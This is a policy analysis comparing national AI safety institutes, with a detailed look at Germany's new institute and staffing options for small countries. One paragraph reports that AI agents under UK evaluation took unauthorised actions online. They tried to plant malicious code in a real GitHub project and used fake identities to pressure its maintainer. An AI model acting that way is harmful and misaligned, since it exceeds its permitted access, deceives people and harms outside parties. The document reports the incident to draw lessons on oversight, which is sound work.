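| Retained skills | Hungary's foresight skills were fading by 2004, and Poland's science ministry closed its foresight department | What share of technical staff stay for two years? Can the institute repeat last year's test without the people who wrote it? |

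These conditions come from a handful of cases, so they work better as warning signs than as a scoring system. A government can also meet some of them only on paper. For example, a minister who must reply to every finding can just say the ministry has noted it, so assessors also need to check whether the reply contains a decision.

Martin Wählisch, who studies AI governance at the University of Birmingham, suggests also judging an institute by its results. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026) proposes recording the models that companies changed after an evaluation, the incidents that authorities averted with the institute's help, and any testing tools or better protection for critical infrastructure that resulted from its work. Counting reports and conference appearances would measure only the staff's activity.

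### Britain as the benchmark

Britain's institute has the best record of surviving political change. A Conservative government created it, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". The ministerial statement that followed, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), described national security as a key pillar of the government's programme. Computer Weekly reports that under Andy Burnham the institute is moving from the science ministry to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as part of a wider reorganisation.

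The move could bring the institute closer to the person who can act on its warnings, but it could also tie the institute more closely to one prime minister. Hungary's technology agency lost its influence in a similar merger, so a reorganisation can do harm even if the work continues. The first British budget after the move will be better evidence of its effect than the announcement.

Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute can clearly analyse advanced models. They designed the simulated company network on which they tested Anthropic's Mythos model. DSIT, the science ministry, reports in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that these tests found dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

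How well the institute retains its expertise is harder to judge. It pays more than the rest of the civil service but less than private companies. How long its specialists stay would be a better measure than its headcount. Its Inspect software preserves some of their knowledge in a form their successors can use.

Britain is weakest on the client, the government that receives the AI Security Institute's findings. The institute describes its job as informing governments so that they can keep the public safe, but this does not specify what a government must do with the information. In a House of Commons exchange in May 2026, published by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said the institute's pre-release work had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The criticism is a little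 unfair to the testers, who could not have stopped a release even if they had predicted the problem.

Wählisch also warns that when an institute relies on goodwill, a company can mention government testing of its model in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found, how it responded, or whether the testers thought the response was adequate. The company then gains some of the institute's credibility regardless of the results.

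The institute also had a serious accident in July 2026, when AI agents it was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them. Its own team discovered what had happened, disclosed it and set out to change its testing practices.

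The accident damages the institute's claim to competence, but the disclosure is some of the best available evidence of its honesty. A new institute should assume it will make mistakes too and, before its first risky test, decide who can stop a run and who will investigate if something goes wrong.

### Eight institutes compared

The British staff figure in the table comes from DSIT, and the British budget comes from a legal analysis of the German plans. The sums for Canada, Australia and Singapore are what their governments promised, which may differ from what the institutes have spent. "Unknown" means that evidence is missing, not that the figure is zero.

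| Country | Budget | Technical staff | Host body | Legal basis | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year | Over 100 | Science ministry, moving to the prime minister's office | Government decision; no power to demand models | Tests of frontier models, a trends report, Inspect |
| Japan | Unknown | Unknown | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision, 2024 | Tests of models' ability to write attack code; joint tests |
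| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | ETRI, a state research institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Test of data leaks, with Singapore |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the host centre, announced 2022 | Unknown | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, 2024 | Led or co-led several joint tests |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 | Unknown | Innovation ministry | Government decision, 2024 | Translation, review and analysis for joint tests |
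| Australia | A$29.9 million, announced 2025 | Unknown | Industry ministry | Government decision, 2025 | Shared in joint tests before the institute existed |
| Kenya | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Ten fraud tasks; translation and review |
| Germany | Not announced | Not announced | Cybersecurity office and network regulator | National Security Council decision, 2026 | None known |

The number of technical staff is the most useful figure for judging what an institute can do, but it is also the one most often missing. Total headcount may include officials, lawyers and event organisers, who cannot test models. Governments could publish the number of engineers at no cost.

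The institutes' budgets differ greatly. Canada's, at C$10 million a year, is less than a tenth of Britain's. But budgets do not explain all the differences in the table. Singapore did far more of the network's joint testing than Canada, and South Korea's institute built its own full test system, which required more than copying other institutes' work.

The copying paradox is the idea that governments import institutions faster than they learn to analyse their own problems. It would predict that AI safety institutes share names but differ in ability, which fits the evidence. It would also predict that they are organised similarly, but the evidence for that is weaker. Singapore put its institute in a university, and Japan put its institute in an agency that promotes information technology. France, as Wählisch notes, avoided creating a new legal entity and joined four existing bodies that deal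 with cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. These governments borrowed a name and a general purpose but adapted them to their existing institutions.

Australia is a stronger counterexample because it was able to do testing work before it had an institute. Months before its government announced one, it ran the 2025 safeguard test in one language by itself and helped lead the cyberattack test.

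Copying another institute's priorities is riskier than copying its tools. Using Inspect saves a small institute months of programming, and ten countries can share it without harm. But if they all copy Britain's list of risks too, they may spend their money repeating tests that Britain does better. Kenya's fraud tasks and Japan's planned benchmarks for AI used in Japan are modest, but each addresses a domestic concern. An institute that can't say which AI failure would hurt its own country most has the weakness that Karo and Kattel saw in the innovation agencies, however well it runs its tests.

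South Korea's institute is the only one in the table known to be based on an AI law. A law makes an institute harder to abolish quietly, but it doesn't guarantee good staff or an audience, and it may not keep the mission from changing. An institute's mission can shift considerably even if the institute stays open. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness.

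### Germany's institute

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). This came more than two years after Germany promised at an international summit in Seoul to support such bodies. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of the plans. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) reports that the digital and interior ministries set up the institute jointly, and that it formally opened in Berlin on 31 August.

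Germany's institute is so far "virtual", with no separate organisation, and draws on two existing authorities. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity regulator, covers attacks and other security risks. The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks and now has a central role in enforcing the EU AI Act in Germany, covers safety. This arrangement let work start within about two months of the decision. However, the institute could lose expertise if either authority recalled its people when its own work became urgent.

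**Mandate.** The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has since promised that the institute will cover more subjects in a second phase. *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) lists technical evaluation, strategic advice to the government and building national expertise among the institute's tasks, and reports that the ministry is worried about losing control of capable models.

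Opinions differ on how wide the mandate should become. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants an institute that is separate from any regulator and researches the most serious risks of frontier models. Its position paper, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), argues that Germany is poorly prepared partly because the government lacks a detailed picture of what these models can do. According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want the institute to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing.

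The wider mandate covers harms that more Germans are likely to experience. But it overlaps with the work of existing regulators, and Hungary's foresight programme showed the risk of having one body make recommendations across a dozen ministries. A narrow start would be easier to do well. Pralle and colleagues also argue for deciding soon, because a developer will be slower to share an unreleased model if the institute might later acquire regulatory tasks.

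Even a narrow mandate should cover more than chatbots and coding agents. Pralle and colleagues argue that the institute should also be able to examine specialised models that create comparable dangers, such as a model of genetic sequences that could help someone design a pathogen. A mandate tied to the EU's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk could exclude such a model.

The government has said clearly that the institute will not regulate, but the institute's current hosts do. A developer might confidentially tell the institute about a weakness, only for BNetzA to use the information to ask the European Commission to act. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute give BSI and BNetzA only general findings about frontier risks, without details that identify a developer.

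Suppose the institute discovers that a model already on sale in Germany can take over a typical hospital network. BSI could warn the hospitals and the public, and the Commission could order the developer to reduce the risk. Neither could do much if the institute told them only that some models are getting better at attacking networks. If the model had not yet been released, the institute would depend on the developer to fix it, because its mandate gives it no regulatory powers.

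Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand corrective action, when the other agencies must be involved, and when the public should be told. This conflicts with the advice to keep developers' information away from regulators. An institute has to report some of what it finds to protect anybody, but it may lose access to unreleased models if it reports everything. The German government has not said publicly how it will choose between the two recommendations.

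An institute could set two disclosure rules before its first test. It would share ordinary findings only with the developer for a fixed period, as security researchers often do with software flaws. It would immediately report findings above a published threshold, such as a working attack on hospitals, to a named minister and the EU's AI Office. Developers would know these terms before they shared anything. Some might still refuse, and the government would then know which companies would share a model only if nobody had to act on the results.

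Proposals for the budget of Germany's AI safety institute range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, and the higher figure is close to what Britain spends. The industry association Bitkom also asks for at least €100 million over the first two years. But on 27 October the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the government had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding.

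German law normally stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. That will make recruitment difficult, because pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023, according to a payroll company's estimate cited by Pralle and colleagues. They suggest setting up the institute as a limited company owned entirely by the state. SPRIND, the federal agency for high-risk innovation, has this form, and a special law lets it decide for itself to pay more when there are compelling reasons. It can also carry 30% of its annual federal funding into later years, which would help an institute whose priorities might change within weeks.

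Making the institute a company wouldn't achieve any of this without a similar law. It also wouldn't protect the institute from politics, because the government would appoint the director and could issue instructions. Pralle and colleagues rightly count that as democratic accountability, but the law or the company's articles should then also guarantee the right to publish findings that ministers dislike.

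Germany's institute has a more obvious client than Hungary's foresight programme did, since the council that created it needs regular assessments of AI risks. No published rule yet requires the council to respond to them. It is too early to judge the institute on the other conditions, though its lack of long-term funding is a bad sign for whether it will survive the next election.

Choosing a permanent location could also slow the institute down. Saarland and Bavaria campaigned to host it, and members of parliament proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. Saarland offered to help with the rent and intends to try again in the second phase. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because the institute will have to brief ministries at short notice, sometimes with classified material.

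### Where the comparison with transition economies fails

AI evaluations go out of date much faster than the Hungarian foresight programme's text, which officials could still use years after its experts wrote it. Britain's finding that Mythos could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment was out of date within a month. A report that waited three years for an interested ministry would describe models that hardly anyone still used. The client is therefore more important than it was in Hungary, because a reply after six months may be useless. Retaining skilled staff is also more valuable than storing reports.

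The EU accession process rewarded countries' reforms with membership. A country that builds a good AI safety institute can hope for an invitation to joint tests and perhaps some early access to models, but no one has promised either. Germany suffered no obvious harm from its two-year delay after the Seoul summit.

Because there is no prize to win, a government that founds an AI safety institute doesn't have to meet a judge's criteria and can leave out whatever it doesn't need. But a finance minister looking for savings can also cut the whole institute.

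The largest difference is that Hungary's panels could learn about Hungarian hospitals and farms by asking the people who worked there, while the developers of frontier models keep much of the important information about their models private, including training data and the results of internal tests. Better staff and a more attentive minister would not give an institute access to those records. Another difference is that governments in transition economies competed for experts with universities and foreign employers, but seldom with the companies they were supposed to examine.

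In a poorly run evaluation, AI agents can attack somebody's computer, as the British agents nearly did. Nothing in the Central European record prepares an institute for that risk, because a poor foresight report wasted only money and paper. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs are a better model for running evaluations, because they separate risky experiments from the outside world and plan for leaks.

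The four conditions still apply despite these differences because they concern how governments use advice, and ministries still ignore reports they did not ask for. The conditions may be necessary, but they are not sufficient, since an institute could meet all four and still have no access to a frontier model before it goes on sale.

### Options for a country with ten specialists

Many countries will never have a hundred technical staff. Ten would cost €1.5 million a year, at €150,000 each including taxes and office costs. Another €500,000 for computing and building tests would bring the total to €2 million a year, under 3% of the British budget. These are round numbers for comparing options and would be too low in a country with high salaries.

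| Option | Extra cost a year (illustrative) | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondments abroad | €100,000 for two people | Experience with frontier testing | Fewer staff at home; some may not return |
| University host | €400,000 at a 20% administration charge | Researchers, students and computers nearby | Academic rewards; weak link to ministries |
| Regional institute | Travel and a long negotiation | Up to 50 specialists if five countries join | No single client; members can leave |
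| One narrow speciality | Little or nothing | Results that others lack | No cover for other risks |

Two specialists at a time could spend a year on secondment at a larger institute, with €50,000 each for moving and housing. They would learn skills that manuals don't teach, such as how to tell whether a model failed a task because of a bad prompt. All ten specialists could go within five years. But the host has to agree, and even Britain and Canada, which already work closely together, have promised only to explore exchanging staff. Confidentiality rules may prevent the visitors from telling their own government what they saw. They may also come home with the host's priorities, or take a job at a frontier lab instead.

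Hosting the institute at a university can work, as it has in Singapore. A university can often hire foreign researchers more easily than a ministry can, and it may already own suitable computers. Its administrative charge would take money that could pay for two or three more specialists, although a separate agency would need administrators too. The greater danger is that academics may neglect routine testing, because they advance by publishing new methods, while a hospital buying an AI system needs someone to repeat the same dull test every time the model changes. The contract should therefore specify the repeated tests, and a ministry should receive the results. Classified information is also harder to handle at a university.

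Five countries that each pay for ten specialists could pool them in a regional institute of fifty, enough for several teams and a secure laboratory. The main drawback is the time needed to reach agreement. German cities competed hard over one institute inside a single country, and five governments would have to agree on a site, a director, a working language and whose questions to study first. If the results are public, any member could stop paying and still read them. Each country should keep at least two of its specialists at home, leaving at most forty for the shared institute, because a ministry with no experts cannot ask the institute good questions or understand the answers.

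A country can specialise in one narrow subject where it has something larger institutes lack, such as a language, a set of medical records or a particular kind of power grid. Norway had rock that was good for detecting Soviet explosions. Kenya, where people rely heavily on mobile payments, could build on the fraud tasks it has already written. But the government may choose badly, or better models may solve the problem within a year. The country will have to trust others on everything else, including biological weapons and loss of control.

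Staff turnover is a strong reason for an institute to work in only a few areas, so that more than one person has each skill. If a quarter of specialists leave each year, a skill that only one person has stands about a 44% chance (1 − 0.75²) of being lost within two years. If two people share the skill and leave independently, the chance of losing both falls to about 19%.

A sensible team of ten has about five skills, with two people for each. A single kind of evaluation can need all five skills, which takes up the whole team. If the team tried to cover cyberattacks, biology and language safety at once, a couple of resignations could end a programme.

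Most countries in this position would probably do best to develop a narrow speciality inside a university or an existing technical agency, with one person abroad at a time. Sending two would leave the team at home dependent on one person for too many skills. A regional institute could come later, once several neighbours have teams that know what they want from it.

The team would still need a client. A health ministry that plans to buy an AI system could ask the team to test it by a fixed date, and promise to publish what it decided and why. The promise would add almost nothing to the €2 million, and outsiders could see within a year whether the ministry had kept it.
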